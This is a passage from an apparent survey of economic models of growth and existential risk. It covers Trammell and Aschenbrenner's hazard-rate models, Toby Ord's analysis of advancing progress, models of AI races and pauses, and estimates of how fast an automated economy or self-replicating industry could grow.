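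Human-made dangers may be far larger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, which is 870 times the natural limit. At that rate, waiting a century adds almost ten percentage points to the risk.

### Less time in danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper is the most developed argument that faster growth makes long-term survival more likely. They begin with the hazard rate, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe per year. Plot it against time, and the area under the curve is the cumulative risk *X*. The probability that people survive for ever is

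*S* = e^(−*X*)

If the hazard rate stays above some fixed level, however low, the area grows without limit and *S* is zero. Long-term survival is possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough to keep the area finite.

In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, and technology passes through each level once. The risk at each level is the hazard there multiplied by the time spent there. Doubling the speed of progress halves that time at every level and so halves *X*.

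For example, suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for a century, 0.3% a year for another century, and close to zero after that. Then *X* is 0.4 and the chance of survival is 67%. If progress is twice as fast, *X* is 0.2 and the chance rises to 82%. People in the faster world would reach the more dangerous period 50 years earlier, and might reasonably feel that growth had made them less safe.

In this model, stopping progress eventually makes a catastrophe certain, because the hazard stays at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably go wrong.

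This argument requires only that faster growth shorten the time people spend in each dangerous stage, not that growth be safe. But it doesn't explain why technology should ever become safe, and if the hazard never falls, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. An online comment, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, adds that people may still be at the foot of a "risk mountain". If the risk would become very high before it fell, stagnation might be better than growth.

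Stagnation would not last forever, but it could still last longer than a safe future. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a stagnant world lasts 1,000 years on average. If climbing the mountain gives a 65% chance of a safe future, climbing is better when that future would last more than about 1,500 years. If the present hazard were one in 100,000 a year, stagnation would last 100,000 years on average, and the safe future would have to last over 150,000.

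### Why richer people might choose safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason for the hazard to fall. At each date a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, either by spending on things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous technology. If *A* is the most that people could consume and *x* is the share they actually consume, consumption is *A* × *x* and the hazard rate is

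δ = *d* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *d* is a constant. Technology makes the world more dangerous, so a 1% rise in *A* raises the hazard by α%. Giving up consumption makes it safer, so a 1% fall in *x* lowers the hazard by β%. The authors assume that β is greater than α. With α at 1 and β at 2, suppose technology doubles what people could consume and they put the whole increase into safety. The doubling of *A* doubles the hazard, halving *x* cuts it to a quarter, and the two together leave it at half its former level.

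Whether people choose to do this depends on how much they value extra consumption. A poor society gains a great deal from consuming more and has a less valuable future to protect, so it gives up no consumption for safety and the hazard rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Past a certain point they start giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve, and Nancy Stokey found the same shape for pollution in 1998.

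For the hazard to fall fast enough, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly as consumption grows. Economists measure how quickly it falls with γ, which also multiplies growth in the Ramsey equation. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the hazard falls too slowly for long-term survival. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, as Ramsey assumed with Bliss, and people can survive for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a typical estimate in economics, so in their model the long-run case for speed rests on reducing risk, not on extra consumption.

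In their simulation, year 0 is 1949 and the present is year 75. The hazard is now about 0.1% a year and starts to fall around year 100. The chance of surviving for ever from now on is about 65%. If technology leapt ahead by ten years, people would skip the risk of those ten years, and the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. In the example with a million-year future, that increase is worth about 7,000 years, while the head start itself is worth at most ten years.

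A ten-year leap would take about 20 years of growth at 3% instead of 2%, which is a large change for a small cut in risk. Lowering the hazard by about 2.6% at every future date would achieve the same improvement. Faster growth also helps in the model because people who expect a richer future have more to lose and so spend more on safety now.

The evidence that people buy more safety as they get richer is indirect. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the rising share of spending that goes to health and sharp growth in research on alternative energy. But healthcare mostly protects the people who buy it, while preventing extinction protects everyone, including people not yet born. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh argued that, for this reason, markets and governments are likely to spend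 too little on preventing extinction.

### What happens at the ceiling

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that output grows exponentially forever, so people can always spend more on safety. With their figures, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, a fifth of the rate at which output grows. People would spend an ever larger share of output on safety, so consumption would grow by only 0.8% a year.

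A ceiling on output stops this process. If output levels off at a million times its present level, their equations give a final hazard of about one in 10,000 a year, so humanity would then survive for about 10,000 years on average. To stay safe, people would give up 99.97% of what they could consume, and they would still consume about 300 times as much as people do now.

Expansion into space wouldn't be enough either. In the model, long-term survival requires the hazard to fall faster than one divided by time. With the paper's figures, output must grow faster than the fifth power of time for that to happen, but even if we expanded at the speed of light, the resources within reach would grow no faster than the third power.

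These results hold only if safety has to be paid for out of output. People might keep finding cheaper ways to stay safe after output stops growing, just as they might keep getting more value from each joule. But anyone who accepts both this model and a ceiling on output should expect a plateau that lasts a long time but not for ever. Faster growth would still reduce the danger before the plateau.

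### When speed adds to the risk

In all these calculations, the danger comes from living with a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider danger from developing it, which they model as a yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If speed doubles, the same progress takes half as many years, and the hazard in each of those years is 2^ζ times as high.

| ζ | Yearly hazard when speed doubles | Total risk over the same ground |
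|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halved |
| 1 | doubled | unchanged |
| 2 | quadrupled | doubled |

The middle row corresponds to the "Russian roulette" model that Jones published in 2016, in which each new technology carries its own risk regardless of how many others arrive at the same time. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a post about the first draft of Aschenbrenner's work, suggested that faster growth might make the hazard curve taller as well as narrower, leaving the area under it much the same. This is what happens when ζ is 1.

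Safety spending can change these results. Once people have started giving up consumption for safety, faster progress lowers the total risk in the model for any ζ below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the paper's figures. The extra danger prompts people to spend more on safety, and one measure can cover many experiments. For instance, testing wastewater for new diseases protects against risks from every laboratory in the area. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't apply to equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself. In its simulation, people have not yet started giving up consumption for safety, and until they do, the threshold is still 1.

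If all the danger came from taking steps, stopping completely would be safest, but people face both kinds of risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), a new version of the paper, looks for the growth rate that minimizes total risk. It concludes that this rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes its statement that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk.

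A simple case shows how much depends on the balance between the two risks. Suppose the yearly state risk is *s*, and the yearly transition risk is *c* multiplied by the square of the growth rate *g*. Covering a distance *D* takes *D*/*g* years, so the total risk is

*X* = *D* × (*s*/*g* + *c* × *g*)

This is smallest when the two yearly risks are equal, at *s* = *cg*². If the state risk is 0.1% a year and the transition risk at 2% growth is 0.025% a year, the safest growth rate is 4%. If the transition risk at 2% growth is instead 0.4%, the safest rate is 1%. If it is 10%, a hundred times the state risk, the safest rate is 0.2%, which is close to stagnation. So someone who shares Bostrom's view that AI's step risk is far larger than today's state risks can accept the model and still want to slow down.

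### If policy is poor

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their results are not an argument against regulating dangerous technology. Growth lowers risk in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They write that a slowdown would lower total risk only if a policy failure were bad enough and lasted long enough to outweigh this benefit.

In their example of how that could happen, safety improves with time and not with wealth, as it might if it depends on slow changes in institutions. People may survive forever if technology grows slowly enough for safety to keep ahead of it, but if it grows too fast, the hazard no longer falls quickly enough and the chance of survival drops to zero. The results also assume that all technologies speed up together. Speeding up methods for engineering viruses but not vaccines would make people less safe.

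Good policy doesn't guarantee survival either. In Aschenbrenner's original paper, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, a catastrophe is unavoidable if a larger economy adds too much danger and research becomes less productive too quickly. Similarly, in the later version, if β is no greater than α, people can avoid a catastrophe only by letting their consumption fall to zero.

Competition between AI companies is an obvious candidate for a policy failure. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence. When the market is small, firms race only if they expect to gain. Above a critical size, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because they don't want a rival to get there first. A planner who chose safety for everyone would not race for that reason. Giving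 each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes a catastrophe more likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

Two recent papers apply the split between state and step risk to AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that slower research adds state risk because it means more months at each level of capability, while step risk depends on how far capabilities advance. But the extra months also let researchers learn more about safety, which lowers every later hazard. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), step risk stops during a pause, while state risk continues but falls as researchers learn.

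The size of this learning effect can determine whether a pause is worthwhile. In the second paper's scenario, the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75%, and a year of safety research cuts all later hazards to 36% of what they would have been. If nearly all the danger still lay ahead, a one-year pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 39%, not counting the risk during the pause. The pause would raise the overall risk only if the risk during that year were above 59%. These figures depend on a rate of learning that the first paper fits to a judgement about risk, not to measurements. If a year of research lowered later hazards by only 5%, a pause would be worthwhile only if the risk during it were below about 7%.

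## 2024 and 2025: Toby Ord on moving progress forward when the future is finite

The comparison of 2% and 3% growth over Cowen's 750 years assumed that both worlds would end on the same date. If the faster world also ended sooner, it would lose some of its best years. Ord worked out how much this matters in two papers. *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, a chapter of the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), sets out the mathematics. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) uses it to question the usual economic argument for faster progress.

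### The future as the area under a curve

In the chapter, Ord draws a graph of how much value humanity produces each year. Someone who cares only about happiness would plot each year's happiness minus its suffering, and other people could include art, knowledge or equality. The area under the curve, from today until humanity ends, is the value of the future. If humanity lasts *T* more years and the average year has value *v̄*, the total is

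*V* = *v̄* × *T*

This works only if people can put rough numbers on value and if, as Beckstead also assumed, the value of one period doesn't depend on the others. The second condition rules out judging the future by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Like Ramsey, Ord gives later years the same weight as earlier ones, and he avoids infinite sums by keeping *T* finite, however large.

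In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on the chapter, MacAskill notes that the formula separates how long the future lasts from how good the average year is, similar to the split between Surviving and Flourishing. He adds that humanity will plausibly last either a short time or an enormously long one, so focusing on drastic changes makes sense for the future's length but not for its quality.

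Ord studies four changes to the curve. An advancement slides it to the left, so everything after today happens *a* years sooner. A speed-up squeezes it horizontally by a factor *s*. If *s* is 1.01, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. This report has so far used "speed-up" more broadly, to include advancements. A gain raises the whole curve by a fixed amount *d*, and an enhancement multiplies its height by a factor *k*.

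Suppose a year like the present one has a value of 1, and the curve rises in a straight line to a ceiling of 10 over the next 1,000 years and stays there until humanity ends in a million years. The whole future is then worth about 10 million present years.

| Change | Size in the example | Formula | Value added, in present years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, end date fixed | 1 year | *a* × (*v*(*T*) − *v*(0)) | 9 |
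| Advancement, end date moves too | 1 year | −*a* × *v*(0) | −1 |
| Speed-up, end date fixed | 1% | (*v*(*T*) − *v̄*) × (1 − 1/*s*) × *T* | 45 |
| Speed-up, end date moves too | 1% | −*v̄* × (1 − 1/*s*) × *T* | −99,000 |
| Gain | a hundredth of today's value | *d* × *T* | 10,000 |
| Enhancement | 1% | (*k* − 1) × *v̄* × *T* | 100,000 |

A 1% speed-up does little if the end date is fixed, because people reach the ceiling only ten years sooner and speeding up the plateau that follows has no effect. If the speed-up also brings the end date forward, it removes about 9,900 years from the plateau.

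The formulas for speed-ups, gains and enhancements apply only to changes that nobody would have made later anyway. Any other change is at most an advancement. Ord thinks farming was probably an advancement, because it began independently in at least five parts of the world. He thinks the phonetic alphabet may have been a true speed-up, because it appeared only once. Lasting gains are also rare, because someone else would have made most discoveries later, as with Edison's light bulb. Ord's best candidates for gains are cases in which people save something irreplaceable, such as a species or a work of art. An enhancement is most plausible just before a society's values become locked in.

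Reducing extinction risk works like an enhancement. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.0125. On a million-year plateau, Ord finds that advancing progress by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, a result much like that of Bostrom's formula. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

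An advancement would be worth more if value grew exponentially until the end. In a 2025 forum post, *Summary thread*, Ord calls such growth unlikely over the very long run. In the chapter, he suggests that value might instead grow with the cube of time as people spread through space. The final year would then be four times as good as the average year, so a one-year advancement would add about four parts in a million to the value of a million-year future.

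### An advancement with a fixed end date, and with a moving one

The first two formulas in the table come from a short argument about areas. Suppose every kind of progress, from medicine to moral norms, jumps ahead by *a* years. Let *A* be the area under the old curve for the next *a* years, and *B* the area from then until the old end date *T*. Let *C* be what the *a* years after *T* would have been worth if humanity had lasted that long.

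Without the jump, people get *A* + *B*. With it, they skip *A*. If the end date stays at *T*, they get *B* + *C*, and the difference is

(*B* + *C*) − (*A* + *B*) = *C* − *A*

When *a* is small, *A* and *C* are almost rectangles of width *a*, with heights *v*(0) and *v*(*T*) respectively. The value added is therefore about *a* × (*v*(*T*) − *v*(0)). The area *B* cancels, so it doesn't matter how long the future is or what happens in the middle. In the example, a one-year advancement replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 10.

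If the end also comes *a* years earlier, people get only *B*. The difference is then −*A*, or about −*a* × *v*(0). In the example, this is a loss of one year at today's value. Every year until the new end date is at least as good as it would have been, and these improvements add up to 9, but humanity loses its last year at the ceiling, which was worth 10. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

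The approximations are accurate to within 5% for advancements of up to a year if value changes by less than 5% a year. Ord expects real advancements to be more like days, since getting the whole world a year ahead might take as much effort as everyone alive puts in over a year.

An advancement could do harm even if the end date is fixed, because civilisation might fade slowly as its stars burn out, leaving its last year worse than the present one. The best kind of advancement lasts until humanity's peak and then disappears. Ord says Bostrom's 2003 argument describes this kind, because reaching the stars sooner doesn't make them burn out sooner.

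### Which endings move?

Ord sorts the possible endings by whether progress changes their date. Progress does not affect the ageing of the Sun, and Ord gives the Earth roughly another billion habitable years. It also does not affect when asteroids hit or supervolcanoes erupt. The endings whose dates it does change include nuclear war and other self-made disasters, a build-up of bureaucracy or decadence, and running out of resources prematurely. The clearest case is an invention that leads to extinction soon after it is made, because faster progress brings both forward.

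The sorting is imperfect because better technology could deflect an asteroid. Ord accepts that progress might lengthen the future this way but doubts that it matters much, because natural extinction risk is below one in 1,000 per century and progress seems to be adding larger dangers. But even small risks matter when the plateau is long. At Ord's upper limit for natural risk, getting protection a year sooner would be worth as much as 100 present years in the example, compared with 9 from the advancement itself. Dangers that progress creates could easily outweigh this gain.

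The same test applies to endings other than extinction. If a dictatorship is going to take over the world permanently and make life worse than it is today, the value of faster progress depends on whether it changes the date when the dictatorship takes power.

### Using up resources sooner

Physical limits can produce endings of both kinds. Sunlight is a flow that lasts as long as the Sun does, however fast the economy grew at first, but a civilisation that lives on a finite stock of resources exhausts it sooner if it grows sooner.

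World3's stock of resources would last about 90 years if use grew by 2% a year. If an advancement puts use one year ahead and civilisation ends when the stock runs out, the end comes about ten months sooner, rather than a full year, because the resources that would have been used in the skipped year are still available.

Whether this is a loss depends on how wellbeing rises with resource use. If wellbeing is proportional to resource use, the advancement makes no difference, because the stock provides the same total wellbeing either way. If each doubling of use adds the same amount of wellbeing, starting from Hanson's subsistence level, the advancement causes a loss equivalent to about nine months of present life, because people use more of the stock in later, richer years, when each unit adds less wellbeing.

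Progress can also make a resource stock last longer. In Stiglitz's model, resource-saving technology lets people cut their use by 5% a year without losing output. Getting that technology a year earlier lowers all later use by about 5% and leaves some of the stock unused. So faster growth brings exhaustion closer when people's ability to use resources grows faster than their ability to save them.

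The same difference matters at the scale of the reachable universe. People would get more starlight by starting to collect it sooner, but feeding matter into black holes would use up a finite stock, so starting sooner would also mean finishing sooner.

### Dangers that come with a date and dangers that come with a stage

Many endings are possible but not certain, so Ord suggests dividing the yearly risk into a part that depends on the calendar and a part that depends on progress. If the risk that depends on progress is a step risk, an advancement only brings it closer, and the loss is again *a* × *v*(0).

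If the second part is a state risk, skipping a year also skips that year's risk. Call the yearly risk *h*, and let *V* now be the expected value of the future. The value added is then

*a* × (*h* × *V* − *v*(0))

With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figures of a 0.1% yearly risk and a 65% chance of long-run survival, the million-year future in the example has an expected value of about 6.5 million present years. Skipping a year of that risk adds 6,500 present years of expected value and loses one present year. At that level of risk, the advancement is good if the expected future is worth more than 1,000 present years. Ord calls Trammell and Aschenbrenner's approach to the range between the two kinds of risk promising.

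Another model gives the opposite result. Growiec and Prettner consider a world run by advanced AI that does not reduce existential risk, where the yearly chance of extinction is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Consumption grows exponentially, so the risk rises by the same amount each year and extinction eventually becomes certain. If the logarithm starts at zero, doubling the growth rate shortens humanity's expected lifespan by 29%. Faster growth makes this world more attractive only if the value of extra consumption falls slowly as consumption rises. The parameter for how quickly it falls has to be around one or below, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5.

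A pause is the reverse of an advancement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the economist Matt Clancy, treats a one-year pause in science as delaying a dangerous period by a year. People live under present conditions for another year and then face the same dangers.

### How likely must a fixed end be?

Nobody knows which kind of ending humanity will have, so the value of an advancement depends on the odds. Let *p* be the probability that the end date is fixed. The expected value is

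*a* × [*p* × (*v*(*T*) − *v*(0)) − (1 − *p*) × *v*(0)]

which simplifies to *a* × [*p* × *v*(*T*) − *v*(0)]. The advancement is good on average if *p* is greater than *v*(0)/*v*(*T*). If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance of a fixed end is enough. Ord gives this case in a footnote and calls it a promising way to rescue the argument for progress.

How hard the condition is to meet depends on how good life can get. If Cowen is right that human life could become perhaps twice as good, and the population stays the same, there must be at least a 50% chance that the end date is fixed. If output rises a million-fold and each doubling adds the same wellbeing, starting from Hanson's subsistence level, the required chance is 18%. If people fill the galaxy and each extra happy life counts in full, the final year could be a billion times as good as this one. A one-in-a-billion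 chance of a fixed end would then be enough, and hardly anyone would put it lower.

The odds are therefore a serious obstacle for someone who expects a stable population on Earth and thinks life can get only a few times better, but no obstacle for someone who cares about the number of future people and expects them to settle space.

### What Ord does and doesn't claim

Economists often value progress without mentioning how humanity ends. Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, supposes that growth in American income per person rises from 2% to 2.1% for one year and then returns to 2%. This makes each of 340 million people $90 a year richer, which comes to $765 billion over the 25 years that the average American has left to work. If medical progress speeds up in proportion, people also live 1.8 days longer, which is worth $479 billion at an official value for a year of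 life and brings the total to about $1.2 trillion.

In Ord's terms, this policy puts Americans about 18 days ahead of where they would have been. The calculation is reasonable for people alive today, unless the end comes within their lifetimes. Ord objects to extending the same reasoning to the whole future. Historians' evidence shows that progress has made life better, but not whether it has also brought the end closer.

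Ord attributes the apparent gain from advancing progress to models in which progress never ends. In these models, if all progress happens a year earlier, each year's people get the next year's benefits and nobody loses out. Ord compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

Ord doesn't estimate which kind of ending is more likely, and he writes, "I am not arguing that advancing progress is a bad thing." Progress may still be better than stasis even if it eventually brings about humanity's end, so a society whose progress is fragile has a reason to protect it. This partly answers the progress advocate Jason Crawford, who described progress as fragile and in need of protection in an earlier conversation with Collier, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*

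Some people say that the world is most stable when the economy grows by 3 to 5% a year. Ord finds this plausible but points out that it would justify speeding growth up when it is 2% and perhaps slowing it down when it is 5%. If growth also brought the end closer, the argument would show only that people have to accept a shorter future to avoid a collapse.

### Favouring some kinds of progress

Since hardly any real policy moves everything forward equally, Ord, like Christiano, suggests differential progress. *Progress studies vs longtermist EA*, an earlier forum post, gives two examples, making AI systems more transparent and improving the rules for publishing biological research that someone could misuse. According to the post, longtermists worry less that progress will stop than that people will mismanage it.

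Differential progress can imply that speeding up some kinds of progress is harmful. Suppose that advancing everything by a year does harm equal to the value of one present year, while advancing only moral and institutional progress by a year does good equal to five. If the effects add up, advancing everything else by a year does harm equal to six. Ord concludes that the argument might justify delaying technological, economic and scientific progress, since nuclear weapons, climate change and large-scale resource depletion all depended on such progress.

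In practice, it is hard to know which fields are safe. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog post that replies to Ord, notes that early nuclear physicists might have foreseen large explosives but only later learned that their work would lead to weapons able to destroy whole cities. Advances in one field also help others in ways that are hard to predict. These problems weaken the case for fine distinctions between fields, but hardly affect clear cases such as testing wastewater for new diseases.

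### Replies to Ord

The same blog post accepts Ord's framework but still argues for faster progress. Its argument is that if humanity destroys itself, it has probably governed itself badly, stayed close to Earth and died young. Futures with a fixed end date therefore probably contain more value, so people should choose faster progress, the policy that works best in those futures.

Fixed-end futures help the argument because their final years are better, which raises *v*(*T*) and lowers the probability that the argument needs. Their greater length doesn't matter, because an advancement is worth the same whether the plateau lasts a thousand years or a billion. According to the post, however, self-made endings could be much more common. If they were 15 times as likely as fixed ones, and fixed-end futures were only ten times as valuable, slowing down would be better. The post still leans towards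 accelerating any technology that has no clear way of adding to existential risk.

The post adds that technology may have done great net harm if animals count, because of factory farming. Someone who thinks the present year is bad overall gives *v*(0) a negative value. Skipping that year then does good even if the end also comes sooner, though most advocates of progress would not want to make this argument.

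In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a Progress Forum discussion, one reader first responded that Ord assumes a zero discount rate. With enough pure time preference, an earlier end hardly matters, and faster progress is good again. Ord had anticipated this and replied that progress would then be "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Another reader suggested a rate slightly above zero because humanity might not survive, but Ord's method already includes that possibility in the end date.

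Barnett argues for setting aside the distant future on grounds other than impatience. Nobody can predict effects over a billion years, and almost nobody would accept a catastrophic war now for the enormous benefits someone calculated it would bring over that time. If the far future is that unpredictable, people can judge faster progress by what it does for those alive today, much as Clancy's calculation does. This argument is reasonable when the end is millions of years away, but weaker if faster progress could bring a catastrophe within decades, because the people who gained the extra income would also be among those who died.

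## 2021 to 2026: how fast an automated economy could grow

In Clancy's calculation, income growth rises from 2% to 2.1% for a single year. An economy in which machines did nearly all the work might grow by 30% a year or more, and reach within decades limits that are centuries away at today's rates. Growth is slower today mainly because nobody can manufacture workers. A company that builds a second factory needs a second workforce to run it. If robots and computers could do those jobs, the first factory could help produce the second one's workforce.

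### Why growth stopped speeding up

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defined explosive growth as world output growing more than 30% a year, which would double the economy every two to three years. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to explain why growth accelerated for most of history and then stopped accelerating. Annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

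In the theory Davidson finds most plausible, new ideas raised output, the extra output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in the richest countries began having fewer children as they got richer, so more output no longer meant more people, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI could restore this feedback loop, because extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

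Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, and the curve reaches infinity in 2047. No economy can produce infinite output, so the curve is useful only as a reminder that growth rates have risen a great deal before.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked through the arithmetic of the loop. They wrote output as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

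where *A* is the level of technology and *K* counts all machines, including those that replace workers. If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. Economists have found that new ideas are getting harder to find, and from their figures Erdil and Besiroglu infer that doubling research effort eventually raises *A* by about 25%. Doubling machines and research together therefore multiplies output by 2.5. The economy can then more than double its investment, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. This works for any β above 0.68.

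Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a computer matching one worker might cost about $15,000, and that an economy saving 20% of its output could then grow by 30% a year, even without new ideas. The estimate depends heavily on how much computation a brain performs. If the computer cost ten times as much, the economy would have to save everything it produced to grow that fast. Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, so a tenfold drop would take about eight years.

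These models treat blast furnaces, lathes and power stations as a single quantity, *K*, so they can't show whether the actual equipment could multiply that fast.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gives rough estimates of how fast the equipment itself could multiply. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to begin after AI has taken over most office work and to pass through three stages.

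At first, AI systems would direct human workers, perhaps by watching through a phone camera and giving advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because average workers might become twice as productive, firms might be three times as well run, and people leaving office jobs might double the manual workforce. These gains happen only once. Next, robots would replace the human workers and build more robots, so growth would compound. Eventually people might develop nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble things, and small objects are generally faster to build than large ones.

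Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the robot population would initially take to double. American manufacturers add about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of physical capital they own, so their capital would take about two years to reproduce itself. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace could do the work of six such workers. It would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would require building factories in weeks, which would be very expensive, so the estimated doubling time rises to one or two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers might bring it down to about a year. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

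The manufacturing estimate leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. The robot estimate depends on several large corrections that roughly cancel out. So the fact that both give a year is only modest evidence for that figure.

Growth could then speed up as people learned to make robots more cheaply. In most industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times. Suppose robot costs halve after every three doublings, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. Any number of doublings would then take less than six years in total, so physical limits on the speed of replication would soon matter more than the starting rate.

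Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for those limits. Some bacterial populations double within hours, but bacteria are too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, while rats take about six weeks. They conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. However, flies and rats eat food that other organisms have grown, so their doubling times don't include reproducing an energy supply, which an automated economy would also have to do.

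### What an input-output table can show

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving, based his estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) on records of what industries buy. He gives the details in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

An input-output table has a row and a column for every industry. The aircraft manufacturing column lists how much aircraft makers spend on inputs such as aluminium, electricity and machining for each dollar of aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder used the American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries.

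A small example shows how such a table implies a maximum growth rate. Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines. In a year, each can make four tonnes of steel or assemble two new machines, each of which takes two tonnes of steel. If 50 machines make steel, they produce 200 tonnes, exactly enough for the 100 machines that the other 50 assemble. Any other division of the work makes fewer new machines. The stock therefore grows at 100% a year. New machines start working at once, so the growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in ln 2 / 1 = 0.69 years, or about eight months.

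The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general case. Let *x* be the list of every industry's output. If nobody consumes anything, output has only three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *Ax* is the material that industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment needed for every industry to grow at rate *g*. Only one value of *g* satisfies this equation when every industry produces something, and that value is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain.

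Binder replaced human labour in the tables with two new industries, one making robots at $30,000 each and one selling computing. If labour costs $30 an hour, a robot that replaces one worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. The table gives his results assuming factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency.

| Assumptions | Growth rate, compounding continuously | Rise in output in a year | Doubling time |
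|---|---|---|---|
| Today's production methods, with robots and computers as workers | 0.79 | 120% | 11 months |
| The same, with costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 80% | 14 months |
| Today's methods, without offices and other things only human workers need | 1.15 | 216% | 7 months |
| The same, with solar panels supplying electricity for everything | 0.48 | 62% | 17 months |
| Older or cheaper methods that suit an economy with abundant labour | 1 to 2 | 170 to 640% | 4 to 8 months |

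Solar power slows growth because today's panels are expensive to build and slow to pay for themselves. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough output to replace that equipment, counting everything its suppliers use. It is about a month for today's power stations and 1.57 years for solar ones. An economy that runs on those panels therefore can't grow faster than 1/1.57, or about 0.64, per year. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth, but cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and burning enough coal or gas for an economy that size would severely damage the climate.

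The last row is faster because present methods are designed to save labour. A modern steel mill might have five workers where a mill in 1947 had fifty, but it needs more machinery for each tonne of steel. If robots made labour cheap, the older mill could be the better choice. It would also make sense to build shorter-lived equipment. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in 30 years, so the later output of a machine that lasted that long would be insignificant compared with the economy's.

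An economy could reach these rates after shifting towards heavy industry. The United States makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast immediately. Binder calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while the number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

All of this is physical output, which Binder does not convert into GDP because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. An economy could make a thousand times as many machines while its measured GDP rose far less.

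### Energy payback time

The solar figure is for panels designed to last for decades. Binder also asked how fast an energy supply could reproduce itself if engineers designed it for that purpose.

The energy payback time of a power source is the energy needed to build it divided by the power it delivers. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all that energy went into making new panels and nothing else limited production, the stock of panels could grow by at most 10% a day, doubling in about a week. Today's solar power stations have a payback time of about a year.

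Thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of energy for making a material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, so most of the savings must come from using less material. Binder's solar panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre. Machines would unroll it across the ground and pin it down with steel staples. It would have two layers of perovskite, a class of crystals that absorb light very strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film would need to last only a year.

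At a sunny site, a square metre of the film would deliver about 40 watts on average and take 4 megajoules to make, so it would generate as much energy as it took to make in little more than a day. But factories need power at night, and the best sites may be far away. With batteries made from iron ore and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the whole system would take 0.9 megajoules to make for each watt it delivers. A watt is one joule a second, so the system would deliver that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. Almost two thirds of the energy goes into making the cables, converters and pylons. If every material took only its thermodynamic minimum energy to make, the time would fall to about three and a half days.

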